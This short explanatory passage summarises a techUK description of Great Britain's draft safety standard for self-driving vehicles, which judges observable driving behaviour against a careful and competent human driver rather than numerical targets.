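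Great Britain is preparing its own definition of safety for self-driving vehicles, based on how they drive. techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* describes a draft with ten principles about observable driving behaviour and no numerical targets. The vehicle must drive as safely as a careful and competent human, which techUK, a trade association, considers a much higher standard than the average driver. Under such a rule, a car could misread a sign and still comply if it drove safely and lawfully, and reading every sign correctly would not guarantee that it complied. Parliament has to approve the final version before it takes effect.
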